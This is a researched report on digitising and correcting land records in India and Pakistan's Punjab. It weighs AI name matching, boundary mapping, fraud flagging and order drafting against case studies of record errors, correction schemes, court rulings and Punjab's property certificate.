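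*Same Entity, Different Script* (Gopal, Patil and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 601 people who each had two known names, such as a birth name and a pseudonym. With questions in Marathi, the small model Qwen2.5-7B accepted that the two names belonged to the same person in 35.1% of true pairs when the names were in Latin letters, but only 8.5% when they were in Devanagari, the script of Hindi and Marathi. It almost never matched the names of two different people. Gemma-2-2b accepted 91.8% of the true pairs in Devanagari, but also about three-quarters of the false ones.

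These are small, older models, and matching a pseudonym is harder than matching two spellings, so a land office should not expect the same percentages. The more useful finding is that moving Qwen's cut-off alone raised its average success on true and false pairs from 52.5% to 87.9%. The model had much of the information it needed, but its default cut-off rejected almost everyone.

Setting the cut-off therefore means choosing between two harms. If it is too strict, an owner's plot stays unlinked, and she may have trouble selling it or claiming a farm payment. A cut-off that is too loose may link the plot to a stranger with a similar name, who could then receive her notices or pass as the owner.

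Showing the clerk several candidates may help, because a clerk who sees only the top match cannot tell when the software has ranked the right person lower on the shortlist. *Pre-Trained Language Models as Zero-Shot Tools for Social Science Research* (2026) reports that almost all the errors in a test on North Carolina voter records were of this kind.

Better spelling software will not settle every case either, because converting a name from one script to another cannot show whether two records with the same name refer to the same person (*When Names Cross Scripts*, 2026). If a village has three men called Ram Singh, the clerk needs a father's name, an address or a deed to tell them apart.

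### Drawing boundaries from the air

Boundary models classify each pixel of an aerial or satellite image as field, edge or background, then turn the result into outlines. In *Fields of the Planet*, Corley, Robinson and colleagues (2026) trained such models on satellite images with pixels about three metres across and tested them in ten countries, from Cambodia to Sweden. A predicted field counted as correct if its overlap with a real one was more than half of their combined area. Even by this generous standard, the best model had an F1 score, which penalizes both missed fields and false ones, of only 46%. The outlines of the fields it did find were off by 7.4 metres on average.

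A square field of half a hectare is about 71 metres wide. If one side is 7.4 metres out, the owner gains or loses about a tenth of the field on the map. Many farms have much smaller plots. Corley, Kerner and colleagues (2026) report in *Fields of The World* that the median field a similar model drew in Rwanda was only 0.06 hectares. In a square field of that size, the same error is almost a third of the width.

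Developers often report how many pixels a model got right, which can hide the errors that owners would care about most. If the software merges two neighbours' fields into one, nearly all the pixels are still correctly marked as farmland, but one neighbour has no plot on the map. In one example from Corley and colleagues, the pixel score was 72%, but the F1 score for whole fields was 27%.

Drone images are much sharper and should reduce the measurement error, but they cannot show a legal boundary that isn't marked on the ground. Two brothers may have legally divided a field that they still plough together, and a tenant may farm two owners' plots as one. If a neighbour has ploughed past the legal boundary, the model would draw the boundary at the edge of the ploughing. *Farmland Extent and Visible Boundary Mapping from 1 m NAIP Imagery* (2026), which used images with one-metre pixels, warns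 that legal boundaries may be impossible to infer from imagery and that its map should not replace a cadastral map.

*Delineate Anything Flow* (2025) presents a model trained mostly on European fields and recommends checking it against local data before using it in regions of small farms, such as sub-Saharan Africa and Southeast Asia. An outline from such a model can save a surveyor time, but the surveyor still has to walk the boundary with the neighbours.

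### Flagging suspicious transfers

A fraud detector compares a new transfer with past ones and gives it a score. It might flag a signature that differs from earlier ones, or a plot that changes hands twice in a week. HM Land Registry uses AI to compare application documents. Its counter-fraud group stopped more than £59 million of fraudulent applications in 2024–25, which it credits to better detection methods, work with other agencies and a free alert service for owners. That total does not measure how many honest applications the checks delayed or how many frauds they missed.

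An example with invented numbers shows why both matter. Suppose a registry handles 1,000,000 transfers, of which 1,000 are fraudulent. Its detector catches 90% of the frauds and wrongly flags 2% of the honest transfers.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fraudulent | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| Honest | 19,980 | 979,020 | 999,000 |
| Total | 20,880 | 979,120 | 1,000,000 |

Only 900 of the 20,880 flagged transfers, or 4.3%, are fraudulent. Honest transfers outnumber frauds by almost a thousand to one, so even a small error rate among them produces most of the flags. If fraud were ten times rarer, fewer than one flag in 200 would be right. If instead the detector wrongly flagged only 0.1% of honest transfers, almost half the flags would be right.

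If the registry froze every flagged transfer until someone proved it genuine, it would hold up 22 honest transfers for each fraud it stopped. A family could lose the house they were about to buy because the sale of their old one was frozen. Another 100 frauds would still go through, perhaps with less scrutiny than before because the detector had not flagged them.

It makes more sense to treat a flag as a reason to call the recorded owner, using contact details from before the application. At half an hour each, 20,880 checks would occupy about six full-time staff for a year. A short hold with a fixed end date would give staff time to call, and the registry could keep a longer freeze for cases where the owner denies the sale or there is other evidence of fraud. Honest sellers should learn at once that there is a hold, why, and whom to contact.

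Real registries would face similar numbers. HM Land Registry's *June 2026 Transaction Data* (2026) counts 350,101 applications to update the register that month. If nearly all were honest, a detector with a 2% false-flag rate would wrongly flag about 7,000 of them. In Karnataka, where roughly 700,000 mutations a year need notice, the same rate would produce about 14,000 false flags. If each flag sent the case to a revenue officer, as an objection does, the revenue courts would receive about an eighth more cases than were filed in 2023–24.

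### Drafting orders, and Bihar's AI programme

A language model can summarise a case file and draft an order for an official to edit and sign. Of the Indian states described here, Bihar has gone furthest towards this, though mostly in its plans. *Bihar Government to Set Up AI Cells in Every District* (Raj, 2026) reports that in March 2026 the land department told every district to form a five-member AI cell headed by a senior revenue official. The cells were to meet every Saturday afternoon, and staff would take a course and an exam. The department aimed to start using AI tools on 1 April and expected free tools such as ChatGPT to help officers draft documents.

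A few days later the department trained the officials who hear land disputes. *Bihar Revenue Department Holds AI Workshop to Speed Up Revenue Cases* (Raj, 2026) reports that the minister said AI could speed up mutation appeals and cases under the state's land disputes law. A parallel order set up AI cells for the land survey, where officials hope the software will detect irregularities in the data (Raj, 2026, *Bihar Government to Introduce AI Tools in Land Survey System*). Bihar also has a five-member state committee, which ThePrint's *Bihar first state to bring AI committee to land dept* describes as the first of its kind in India. Its tasks include finding uses for AI, such as automatically verifying land records, and writing procedures for them. These reports describe orders, training and plans, but give no figures on cases decided faster or on errors in drafts.

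The closest evidence on accuracy is discouraging, though it comes from Bangladesh. Hasan and colleagues also asked their six models 300 questions about the khatians. On 118 of them, including some about an owner's share and some that required several steps of reasoning, no model answered correctly. Stronger models would surely do better, but an official using a free tool may not have one. Bihar would need to test its officers' tools on its own cases.

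A mistake in a draft order can be hard to spot because the rest reads well. If the draft gives a widow a third of a field instead of half, a busy officer may check the names and sign, and she must then appeal an official order. She would have a better chance if the file showed that software had drafted the order and which documents it had used. This is one reason to log the model and its version.

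Free tools also create a privacy problem. Munim and colleagues kept their working system inside the government office because the records contain personal data. An officer who pastes a family's dispute into a public chatbot sends the same kind of data to an outside company.

### Proposals in Gujarat and Delhi

Gujarat's plans are at an earlier stage. At a revenue department meeting in May 2026, an academic from the Indian Institute of Technology Gandhinagar suggested using AI to verify documents, match survey numbers and predict fraud, according to Punjab Kesari's *Gujarat Revenue Dept focuses on AI, blockchain and GIS* (2026). The session also covered bias, audits and human oversight. Officials expected the meeting to inform later reforms, but the report mentions no system in use.

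An earlier national conference in Gujarat recommended that states use AI to modernise land records. The Secretariat's *AI, ML & Blockchain To Redefine Land Ownership Records In India* reports that all the states agreed. Jayanti Ravi, a senior Gujarat official, cautioned at the conference that technology alone would not deal with the growing number of revenue cases and that the state also had to simplify its procedures.

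India's central government uses AI elsewhere in rural administration. The Press Information Bureau's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transforming Rural India* (2026) lists tools that write minutes of village meetings, translate between Indian languages, answer farmers' questions and monitor ponds by satellite. None of these tools reads a deed or changes a land record entry.

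## How do wrong entries arise, and why do they survive?

Most of the wrong entries that Indian landholders now complain about came from typists, old registers and databases, without any AI. An AI model can make the same kind of mistake as a typist, such as misreading one digit of a plot number. The cause matters to an owner because it determines what evidence would expose the error.

| Cause | What the owner finds | What would expose it |
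|---|---|---|
| Legacy record | A dead ancestor is still the holder | A family tree or later deeds |
| Data entry | A missing digit, a blank or a stranger's name | The paper page that the typist copied |
| No field for the real situation | Shares, tenants or community rights are gone | An older form that had room for them |
| Failed match between databases | A plot or payment is missing from a second system | The two records side by side |
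| Map and text disagree | The recorded area or plot does not fit the ground | A survey of the field |
| Insider with valid access | A new holder, with no real transfer behind the name | The case file and the log |

### Paper, typing and missing fields

The Bihar volume of *Evaluation of Quality of Land Records* has some of the better figures on how common each type of error is. Researchers checked 100 parcels in two villages. In 43% of the records, nobody had entered an inheritance, and some of these still named an ancestor from three generations back. In another 8%, the recorded ownership differed from the ownership on the ground for other reasons, such as an extra or missing name. Errors from typing and conversion were less common. Account and plot numbers were missing or zero in 6% of the records, names were wrong in 2%, and 5% were not online.

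State and district officials helped choose the villages, so the percentages may not hold for all of Bihar's 43.2 million records. Still, far more errors seem to have come from the paper records than from typing. About 40% of the records in these villages were in ancestors' names, half the 80% that a lawyer gave the Supreme Court.

Digitisation did not cause these inherited errors, but Singh warns that it can give them "new authority". Many holders also see no reason to act, and a third of those with out-of-date records said it did not matter because the family farmed the land peacefully. That is reasonable as long as nobody wants to sell the land or borrow against it.

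Copying the registers added new errors. Scroll.in's *How can an entire hamlet become landless overnight?*, a report from Jharkhand's 2019 election campaign, quotes an unnamed land records official who blamed the private data-entry firms that district administrations hired between 2008 and 2016 to type up the paper records. One farmer, Mohamed Kalamuddin, found a man he had never heard of listed as a sixth claimant to 23 acres that Kalamuddin owned with four relatives. Two years after he asked for a correction, the name was still there.

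Some errors come from the design of the software. Andhra Pradesh's handwritten village register had a column for the person cultivating each plot, often a tenant. According to the Pulitzer Center's *In Andhra Pradesh, Software Flaws Aid Land Grab* (2025), revenue officials told an activist that the online version fills this column with the owner's name whenever someone updates the owner's details. If so, the software makes these entries without any official deciding that the tenant has stopped farming. The state counts about 1.6 million tenant farmers, and a 2014 commission estimated 2.4 million. The government now gives tenants separate cultivator cards, which expire after eleven months.

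Joint and community holdings also fit poorly in a list of individual owners. In the two Bihar villages, 13% of the records named several holders, but none stated each holder's share. In parts of Jharkhand, the descendants of the families who first cleared the forest own land together. People's Archive of Rural India's *Adivasis of Jharkhand landless in their own land* cites researchers who found that the digital records leave out such community rights and list the land as private property. In Kosambi village, residents farm 83 acres that their ancestors had set apart for a landlord. Local lawyers say that the landlords' rights ended with the land reforms of the 1950s, but their descendants now find such plots online and sell them. When would-be buyers came to fence the land in June 2022, the villagers sat in the fields until evening and then sowed a crop.

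### Mismatches and insiders

An owner whose entry is correct can still run into trouble if the plot is missing from another database. In Chhattisgarh, farmers who want to sell paddy to the state must have their plots verified through a digital crop survey and an inspection app. Nai Dunia's *जांजगीर में धान खरीदी से पहले बड़ा संकट* (2026) reports that 361,749 plots in one district were missing from both systems just before the buying season.

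Mismatches of this kind cause only some of the missing payments. LibTech India, a research group, analysed PM-KISAN data on more than 5.6 million registered farmers in Andhra Pradesh and found that over 417,000 had never received a payment. Problems with Aadhaar, the national identity number, accounted for only 8.4% of the missing money, while bank rejections and action by the state accounted for nearly two-thirds.

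Outdated maps cause a different problem. When heirs in Bihar divide a plot, each gets a separate record with an area, but all the records keep the old plot number and nobody redraws the map. A brother's record may correctly give him half an acre without showing which half-acre is his. In the village of Nirpur, the map of 1906–07 showed 94 parcels. By the time of the new survey, the village had 152 records naming 181 holders, and the surveyors drew 242 parcels. Bihar reports that it has linked all its maps to the records, but the evaluation found no such link for individual parcels. One official put the number of linked records at about 30,000, which the researchers could not confirm.

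Even when officials know about a mismatch, they may not fix it permanently. CAG's *Land Revenue*, a 2014 report by India's national auditor, examined the software that Karnataka's survey office used. If the survey register and the record of rights gave different areas for a plot, the software sent the case to the tahsildar for correction. It did this for every application, without checking whether the tahsildar already had the same problem on file. The auditors counted 683 referrals for 313 plots. In six cases the tahsildar had already made the correction when the next request arrived.

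Wrong entries made with a valid login are especially hard to spot because they look like routine ones. In Gadabapalam, a hamlet of about 400 people in Andhra Pradesh, a village officer reported that eight tribal farmers had agreed to hand over 23.4 acres to an Indian living abroad in exchange for money. The farmers say the report is false. In February 2025, the online record listed that person as both owner and cultivator. The villagers obtained the file through a right-to-information request and found that some required signatures were missing, including the revenue officer's. The tahsildar had not answered the reporter's questions when the Pulitzer Center published the story, so this is mostly the villagers' account.

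Jagran (2026), a Hindi newspaper, reports that the state of Bihar planned to recheck the documents for government land and cancel fake jamabandis by 31 October. Genuine holders who have lost their papers could also have their entries cancelled.

### Half an acre in Khunti

Basingh Munda farms in Daragama, a village of about 500 people in Khunti district, Jharkhand. Most residents belong to the Munda and Oraon, two of India's Adivasi, or indigenous, peoples. Basingh and his brothers grow paddy and millet on land still recorded in their great-grandfather's name. Pulitzer Center's *In the Land of Birsa Munda’s Rebellion, a New Dispossession* (2026) reports that the family's 2017 records listed the holding as 52 acres and 52 dismil (hundredths of an acre). In 2023 Basingh received an online tax receipt for 52 acres and 5 dismil.

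Nobody had told the family that the government was digitising their record or asked them to check the result. The loss of 47 dismil, almost half an acre, looks like a typing error in which 52 became 5, but the investigation includes no official explanation. Kalyan Nag, an activist from a nearby village, pointed to two other holdings that had shrunk by 18 and 29 dismil.

Basingh suspects that the government had a hidden motive, and says that some plots have disappeared from the online records. Careless typing that dropped the last digit of a number could explain part of the pattern, but not the missing plots. Dropping the last digit always makes a number smaller, so repeated slips would shrink one holding after another and could easily look deliberate. People whose recorded holdings grew would also have less reason to complain.

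Save The Khatiyan, a group of activists, lawyers and researchers, found that most of the online records left out the village notes, which cover matters such as irrigated land and pending disputes. Its surveys and others also found missing names, plot numbers entered as 0, and plots under someone else's name. The investigation reports hundreds of farmers with shrunken holdings but does not give the number of records checked, so readers cannot calculate an error rate from it.

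The state government acknowledged errors in the online records in a 2020 circular, and land tax was collected by hand instead in areas with hereditary clan leaders. Sukesh Ranjan, a circle inspector (a local revenue official), said digitisation had benefits and compared it to the move to online banking. He also accepted that records were missing and that corrections were still going on after eight years, and he could not say when they would end. The state's website carries a disclaimer that its records are for information only, but the government uses them for much more.

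Basingh submitted his documents in 2023 and 2024, but the entry was still wrong in January 2025. The revenue office is 20 kilometres away, and villagers often have to go more than once, losing a day's work each time. Elina Horo, an activist in Ranchi, the state capital, says that people sometimes spend 60,000 to 70,000 rupees on a correction, which is at least ten years of PM-KISAN payments. In 2023 thieves stole survey maps from a high-security office in Ranchi, and the lawyer Rashmi Katyayan says this left nothing to check the online maps against.

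### How an error spreads

Basingh learned of the error from a tax receipt, and many other owners also find out by chance. In Chatterjeepuram, a village in Andhra Pradesh, farmers downloaded their records in April 2025 and found that their names had disappeared. They could show this only because they had kept a printout from 2016. An online record with the wrong name looks as complete as a correct one, and an owner without an old copy has little to compare it with.

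An error can also weaken an owner's evidence against it. In 1973, nineteen Oraon families in Naya Toli, a hamlet in Jharkhand, bought 108 acres together. When they went to pay their land tax in 2017, staff at the service centre showed them that the online record named the man who had sold them the land, and refused their payment. Landholders in this region use tax receipts to prove continued possession, and by late 2019 the families had gone three years without one. Scroll.in reports that local officials looked at their ownership papers and told them nothing could be done because the system was all online.

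Other systems copy the error. Andhra Pradesh's land database supplies details to the agriculture department and the system that pays benefits. In Kasimkota village, twelve farmers from the Madiga caste, each with half an acre granted by the state in 1996, found that their names were missing from the land record and their farm payments had stopped. A senior local revenue officer called it a technical glitch. She said such complaints go from the tahsildar to a superior, then to the District Collector and finally to a technician, which can take three months. The agency that runs the database says it only provides the land details and has no part in the payment schemes, so farmers may have to pursue two offices.

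The error becomes much harder to undo when somebody buys the land. Faguwa Oraon's grandfather bought 1.2 acres in Dumari, also in Khunti district, from a landlord in 1930. The family has rent receipts up to 2015. After the online system started in 2016, the record listed the landlord's descendants and later showed at least two further sales. In 2020 people came to mark out the plot, and it now has a brick wall around it. Faguwa told the People's Archive of Rural India that he had spent more than 20,000 rupees trying to get the land back.

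Under India's system of presumptive title, Faguwa may still be the owner. But to get the typing error corrected, he would now have to oppose a buyer who paid for the land, may have trusted the record in good faith, and will probably fight to keep it. A local revenue official said her office usually sends disputes with landlords' descendants to court.

### Parimarjan, Bihar's correction scheme

Bihar has built a separate online service, Parimarjan, for correcting its digitised records. *Launch of Parimarjan Portal in Bihar* (Ranjan, 2020) dates the launch to 13 May 2020, but the evaluation dates it to 2018. A second version, Parimarjan Plus, followed. According to *PARIMARJAN*, a page from Bihar's Revenue and Land Reforms Department, public feedback had shown errors in names, account and plot numbers, areas and land tax.

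A landholder applies online through Parimarjan, and the circle officer, the revenue official in charge of a sub-district, handles the correction. Landholders can also ask the office to add a record that it never digitised. They cannot use Parimarjan to correct a wrong plot number, account number or area in a record created through an online mutation. Those corrections need an appeal to a more senior official, so some newer errors are harder to fix than old ones.

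In March 2026, the department announced limits of 15 working days for correcting a misspelt name, 35 for errors in plot numbers and similar details, and up to 75 for cases that need a field visit or a detailed inquiry, according to *Land Record Errors in Bihar to Be Fixed Within 15–75 Days* (Raj, 2026). Earlier guidelines had set a limit of one month. The Patna High Court (2024) heard a petition from a landholder who had applied in March 2024 and by the end of September was asking only for a decision. The state's lawyer did not object. Patna Press, a local news site, reports that the department's own review later found widespread negligence in the handling of online applications.

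During an application drive from 16 August to 20 September 2025, Bihar received 3,343,552 requests to correct errors, or about seven for every hundred digitised records. It also received 568,751 requests to digitise offline records (Patna Press published the department's totals). Some requests must be duplicates or mistaken, and many people with wrong records surely never applied.

Nine months later, officials were still scanning and uploading the applications. Thakur (2026), in *46 Lakh Land Applications Under Review in Bihar*, reports that 4,625,957 applications were pending in June 2026, including inheritance and partition cases, slightly more than the totals announced for the whole 2025 drive. Before a special push that month, officials had uploaded only 26% of them to the portals. A week later they had uploaded 60%, leaving about 1.8 million. These government figures measure scanning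 and uploading, and do not show how many records anyone corrected.

The independent evidence on outcomes is thin. In the two-village survey, 11% of respondents, only about eleven people, reported an error in the recorded area. A third of them had applied through Parimarjan and were still waiting. The others had not applied, mostly because the process took too long or they had noticed the error late. Some errors in names were corrected, which took between 15 days and a year and a half.

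Singh reports that Bihar cut its pending mutation cases from 842,000 to 132,000 within a year. He is right that digitising the old records without a correction process would have preserved their mistakes. But a scheme that corrects records only when someone applies will miss the many families who do not know that their record is wrong or see no need to change it.

### How many errors survive

A simple formula shows how an official's check and a notice to the owner work together:

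**wrong entries left = N × e × (1 − c) × (1 − n × u × o)**

N is the number of entries, and e is the share that are wrong when made. An official catches a share c of those errors. For the errors the official misses, n is the chance that a notice reaches the affected person, u is the chance that a person who receives it understands it, and o is the chance that someone who understands it objects in time.

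The following inputs are invented. Suppose a registry makes 1,000,000 entries and 0.5% of them, or 5,000, are wrong. Let n be 0.6, u 0.7 and o 0.5. Their product is 0.21, so 21% of the errors the official misses are corrected because of notices. If the official catches 60% of the errors, 2,000 get past and 1,580 of those survive. If software replaces the official and catches none, 3,950 survive.

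Without an official, 3,250 errors would survive even if every notice arrived, so better delivery alone would not make up the difference. Getting back to 1,580 errors through notice alone would require raising all three chances to about 88%.

Automation could also compensate by making fewer errors. In this example, the error rate would have to fall from 0.5% to 0.2%. Software that takes the seller's name from the existing record might achieve some of that reduction. The assumption that the official catches 60% of errors is also generous for an office where staff sign whatever arrives. If c was already close to zero, removing the official would do little harm.

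Jharkhand's farmers received no notice when the state digitised their records, so n was zero for them, and every error that officials missed stayed in the record until someone happened to find it. The formula also assumes that every timely objection succeeds, but Basingh Munda asked for a correction two years in a row and got none. If offices acted on only half of the objections, 4,475 errors would survive instead of 3,950.

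Using averages probably makes the result too optimistic as well, because errors are likely to cluster in records that are already out of date, where notice works worst. If the recorded holder died thirty years ago, the notice may be addressed to him and never reach the granddaughter who farms the plot.

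## What happened when Pakistan's Punjab computerised its land records?

Pakistan's Punjab began computerising its land records in 2007. In 2026, officials in Lahore, the provincial capital, were still trying to clear more than 20,000 problems with mutations. That year the province also suspended a new property certificate eight weeks after making it compulsory. Officials still decide on changes to Punjab's database, and none of the errors reported there came from AI.

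### From patwaris to record centres

Under the paper system, a patwari kept the village registers and issued the fard that an owner needed for a sale. Owners couldn't get one elsewhere, so they had little choice about the price. In 2016 Maqbool Ahmed Dhawla, a deputy director of the computerisation project, said people used to pay thousands of rupees for an ownership document that now cost 150, according to The Express Tribune's *New authority for land record management on the cards* (2016). He also said the manual system had left room to falsify data, which helped land grabbers.

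The project cost 12 billion rupees and moved the work to service centres. By Dhawla's account, 3,000 officials there did what had taken 8,000 patwaris. An owner could get the document in 30 minutes, and a transfer took 50 minutes. These are the project's own figures. The article gives 2,500 villages and 20 million landowners, which would mean 8,000 owners per village, so the village count is probably missing a zero.

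Dhawla also said that the project had found more than 4.7 million errors in the old documents. That is almost one for every four landowners, but he did not say how many the staff had corrected or what counted as an error, so the total may count a misspelt name the same as a missing heir.

In February 2026 Punjab's governor issued an ordinance that made land transfers digital and limited patwaris to processing inheritances, as Zulfiqar (2026) reports in *Punjab toughens property protection laws*. In the two villages surveyed in Bihar, unrecorded inheritances were by far the most common error, so patwaris may have kept the part of their job that most affects the records' accuracy.

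### The 2017 Act

The provincial assembly gave the new system a permanent legal basis in February 2017 by passing *The Punjab Land Records Authority Act 2017*. The Act set up the Authority, which maintains the computerised records and must run at least one record centre in each tehsil, or sub-district.

Under section 16, land records, including the Authority's computerised ones, are presumed true "until the contrary is proved or a new entry is lawfully substituted". The province already had a similar presumption for the record of rights, but the Act defines land records much more broadly, to include any electronic information about land or buildings. It also treats everything the computerisation project had already typed up as if the Authority had prepared it under the Act, so on that wording an entry mistyped in 2010 is also presumed true.

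Section 19 applies a chapter of the Punjab Land Revenue Act of 1967 to appeals, reviews and revisions. In an appeal, a higher official reconsiders an order. In a review, an official reconsiders an earlier order from the same office, and in a revision, a superior examines what a lower office has done. These procedures suit an owner who disagrees with a revenue officer's decision on a mutation, but they work less well for a typing error because no official made an order that the owner could appeal.

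Section 20 is more useful to that owner, but it is short and leaves corrections to the "relevant authorities" under the existing land laws and rules. It doesn't set a deadline, require the Authority to look for errors itself, or specify who must be told about a proposed correction. The yearly audits required by the Act cover the Authority's accounts, not the accuracy of its records.

Section 26, headed "Indemnity", protects the Authority and its staff from being sued or prosecuted for anything they do in good faith. An owner who loses a sale because of an honest typing mistake therefore gets no compensation under this Act.

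### Correcting an entry by fard badar

A fard badar corrects the record without a new transfer. ARY News' *Get your land record corrected in Punjab* (2025) describes the procedure the Authority published in December 2025.

Suppose a family owns 12 kanals (1.5 acres), but a typist entered 2. The owner takes an original identity card to a service centre, where staff check it, take a photograph and biometric data, and issue a token. An official looks up the record and decides whether the mistake came from data entry or from the field staff's records. The data-entry or field staff prepare the fard badar, and the official registers it and passes it to the head of the centre, who compares the revised entry with the existing one. Finally, the Assistant Director Land Records holds an inquiry and verifies the correction if the evidence is good enough.

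Correcting the entry should be simple if the paper register plainly shows 12. It is harder if the page is missing or the patwari originally wrote 2. The case then depends on the field staff, who may have to admit their own office's mistake. The published steps have no time limits, so an owner cannot easily tell whether an inquiry is slow or abandoned.

Another owner can also hold up the correction. If the missing ten kanals now appear under a cousin's name, restoring them means reducing the cousin's entry. The published steps don't include notifying the cousin, though a fair inquiry would require it. If the cousin objects, the matter becomes an ownership dispute, which the record centre cannot settle.

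In May 2026, Lahore's district administration gave its staff 30 days to resolve 20,759 mutation-related issues, according to Butt (2026), in *Lahore admin moves to address land record discrepancies*. These included partly completed transfers and errors in the digitised records. About a third of the issues, 6,991, were at the Raiwind record centre.

The administration also ordered staff to resolve 6,377 missing mutations and 1,309 cases involving khewats, the numbered ownership holdings in the record of rights. The missing mutations may not be included in the 20,759, because the Shalimar centre had 1,383 missing mutations but only 1,305 mutation issues.

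To meet the deadline, staff would have had to settle almost 700 mutation issues a day, including weekends. That might be possible for transfers that were already approved and only needed typing in, but it leaves little time to investigate a dispute between two families. The figures cover a backlog that officials knew about, so they are not an error rate for Lahore's records.

### A correction that came a century late

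In January 2026 Pakistan's Federal Constitutional Court explained when revenue officials can correct an entry and when an owner has to sue (Rizvi, 2026). In the case, *Faiz Ullah Khan versus Member Board of Revenue Punjab*, a family from Layyah district said their ancestors had gained land through one mutation in 1907 and two in 1913. A revenue officer had approved all three because of a civil court's decree, but nobody had entered them in the record of rights.

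The family asked the district's revenue office to do so in September 2020. The office refused in December 2021, an Additional Commissioner allowed the family's appeal in April 2022, and the Board of Revenue, the province's highest revenue authority, reversed that decision in August. The High Court dismissed the family's petition in October 2025. When the Constitutional Court refused to hear a further appeal, no court had decided who owned the land.

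The judges held that revenue officials may correct only mistakes whose facts are undisputed. In a hundred years, other people had probably bought parts of the holding in reliance on the record, and none of them were before the court. It would have been unfair to rewrite their entries without hearing them. The judges said the remedy in such cases was a civil suit for a declaration of rights, but they also counted the long, unexplained delay against the family.

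Old errors can sometimes still be corrected. The judgment cites a 2013 Supreme Court case in which a land consolidation had wrongly reduced a co-owner's holding. The Board of Revenue corrected the record, and the Supreme Court rejected the argument that a 17-year-old case was too old to reopen. There was "hardly any controversy" about the mistake, because the other side could not justify its claim to the extra land.

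The Layyah family's lawyer argued that time limits cannot protect revenue entries that result from misrepresentation. The judgment sets out this argument at length, but the judges did not adopt it, and the family lost. The judges also disagreed with the lawyer's claim that revenue entries carry no presumption of correctness. An owner who discovers an old fraud therefore cannot rely on this case to excuse a late claim.

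The court's rule protects innocent buyers, but it also favours anyone who benefits from a wrong entry. That person can move the case from a record centre to a civil court by disputing a correction, and the civil court presumes that the entry is true.

### Possession within ninety days

Civil suits over land in Pakistan can last for decades. In October 2025, Chief Minister Maryam Nawaz approved the Punjab Protection of Ownership of Immovable Property Ordinance, which gave committees led by deputy commissioners, the heads of district administration, 90 days to resolve land disputes. She argued that some families had waited generations for a decision, according to The Standard's *Punjab C.M. Warns Stay on Property Dispute Law ‘Emboldens’ Land Grabbers*. The Layyah family's five years without a ruling on ownership lend some support to her argument.

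On 22 December 2025 the chief justice of the Lahore High Court, Aalia Neelum, suspended the law. She asked how a revenue officer could hand over property while a civil court was still hearing the case. She was also concerned that a person who lost a house this way had no right of appeal and that the High Court could not order a temporary halt. She said that under such a law even the chief minister's family residence "could be vacated within half an hour" (Dawn, *LHC CJ suspends operation of Punjab land protection ordinance*, 2025).

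Business Recorder's *LHC suspends Punjab property ordinance, 2025* (2025) reports that she also said fake registrations and fraudulent papers were routine, and asked whether revenue officials accused of issuing false documents should be handing over people's property. She ordered the reversal of every transfer of possession made under the law.

The committees had also exceeded their legal powers. The law they were using left decisions on illegal occupation to tribunals, which the government had not set up, so the committees were fast partly because they decided these cases themselves. A government lawyer admitted that they had overstepped, according to ARY News' *LHC CJ issues Interim order against Punjab Property Ownership Law*. A few days later the chief justice suspended committee orders in ten districts. According to Dawn's *LHC CJ overturns DC led committees decisions on property possession*,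 she explained that the question was whether a deputy commissioner could decide who owned the land, not who owned it.

The chief minister replied that the suspension would help "land-grabbing mafias". The Pakistan Bar Council, which regulates lawyers, demanded that the government withdraw the law, according to the EUAA, the European Union's asylum agency.

In February 2026 the government changed the law with a new ordinance. Complaints now go to a tribunal of serving judges, which has three days to ask a committee of officials for a report. The committee has 30 days to submit it, and the tribunal has another 30 to decide. The total is 63 days, down from the original 90. The High Court has since named 36 judges to act as tribunals, according to *New Punjab property rights protection system*, an article on the property website Zameen.com.

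This answers the objection that officials were acting as judges. But a tribunal with 30 days to decide has little time to hear witnesses and will probably rely heavily on the committee's report and the land record. If the record is wrong, the true owner has about two months to disprove it.

The High Court formed a three-judge bench to hear the challenge to the law itself from 23 February (*LHC forms bench to hear Punjab property law pleas*, The Express Tribune, 2026). News reports since then do not record a final ruling. A provincial ordinance in Pakistan expires after 90 days unless the assembly extends it or passes it as an Act, so anyone using the tribunals in December 2026 would need to check whether the February changes are still in force.

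### What the Green Property Certificate checks

The government's other response to bad records was to check each property before a sale. An official at the Authority told Dawn that a fard does not prove that the seller occupies the land or that the property is free of legal problems (*Punjab govt launches project to replace Fard with green property certificate*, 2026). The Green Property Certificate was meant to cover both. ARY News' *How to obtain Punjab Green Property Certificate?* (2026) lists ten steps, which amount to five main checks. The last column gives an example of what each check could miss.

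| Check | Who is involved | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Record centre staff, using the national identity database | A recorded holder who is not the true owner |
| Past transfers, taxes, mortgages and court cases | The Authority | An inheritance that nobody entered |
| Boundaries and area | A surveyor with GPS equipment | A legal boundary that no longer shows on the ground |
| Possession | Two neighbouring owners and revenue officials | Neighbours who side with an illegal occupier |
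| Objections within 15 days | Anyone who sees the notice on the Authority's website | An owner who never looks there |

This is close to what Singh, the former head of Bihar's land department, proposes for serious disputes. It is also a much stronger check than Karnataka's auto-approved mutation, because in Punjab an Assistant Director reviews the case after the notice period even if nobody has objected.

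The Authority assigned five surveyors to each tehsil to do this work, according to *Green Property Certificate made must* (Adnan, 2026). Every sale, gift and mortgage would need a visit, and if each surveyor managed four a day, a tehsil could process 20 properties a day. Even an undisputed case would take more than two weeks because of the notice, whereas in 2016 the project had promised the old document in half an hour.

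The Authority also overstated what the certificate could do. In May 2026 it told people in Lahore that the certificate would become the only recognised proof of ownership (Rehman, 2026, *PLRA shares important update on property ownership documentation in Lahore*). But under presumptive title, a court can still find that someone else owns the land. The 2017 Act has no compensation scheme for a buyer who pays 950 rupees for a certificate and then loses the property.

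### Compulsory for eight weeks

Dawn reported in April that Sahiwal district would switch on 1 May, Lodhran and Hafizabad on 1 July, and the whole province by December. On 22 June the Board of Revenue brought the schedule forward, ordering an end to fards for transactions from 1 July in every district except those three, according to The News' *Green Property Certificate system to operate from July 1* (2026). The three were probably left out because they had their own orders. Owners could still get an ordinary extract of the record, but they could not use it to sell.

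The retreat began within days, and reports of it conflict. On 11 July, ProPakistani's *Punjab Restores Manual Land Record Certificates* (2026), citing the official notification, reported that fards would return at first only in areas without digitised records. On 27 July, Mehmood's *Punjab's property reform hits ground hurdles* (2026) reported the reverse, that the Authority had resumed issuing extracts in computerised areas and had no clear policy for the others. The rule may have changed between the two dates. Either way, a seller that month could not have learned from these reports which document to bring.

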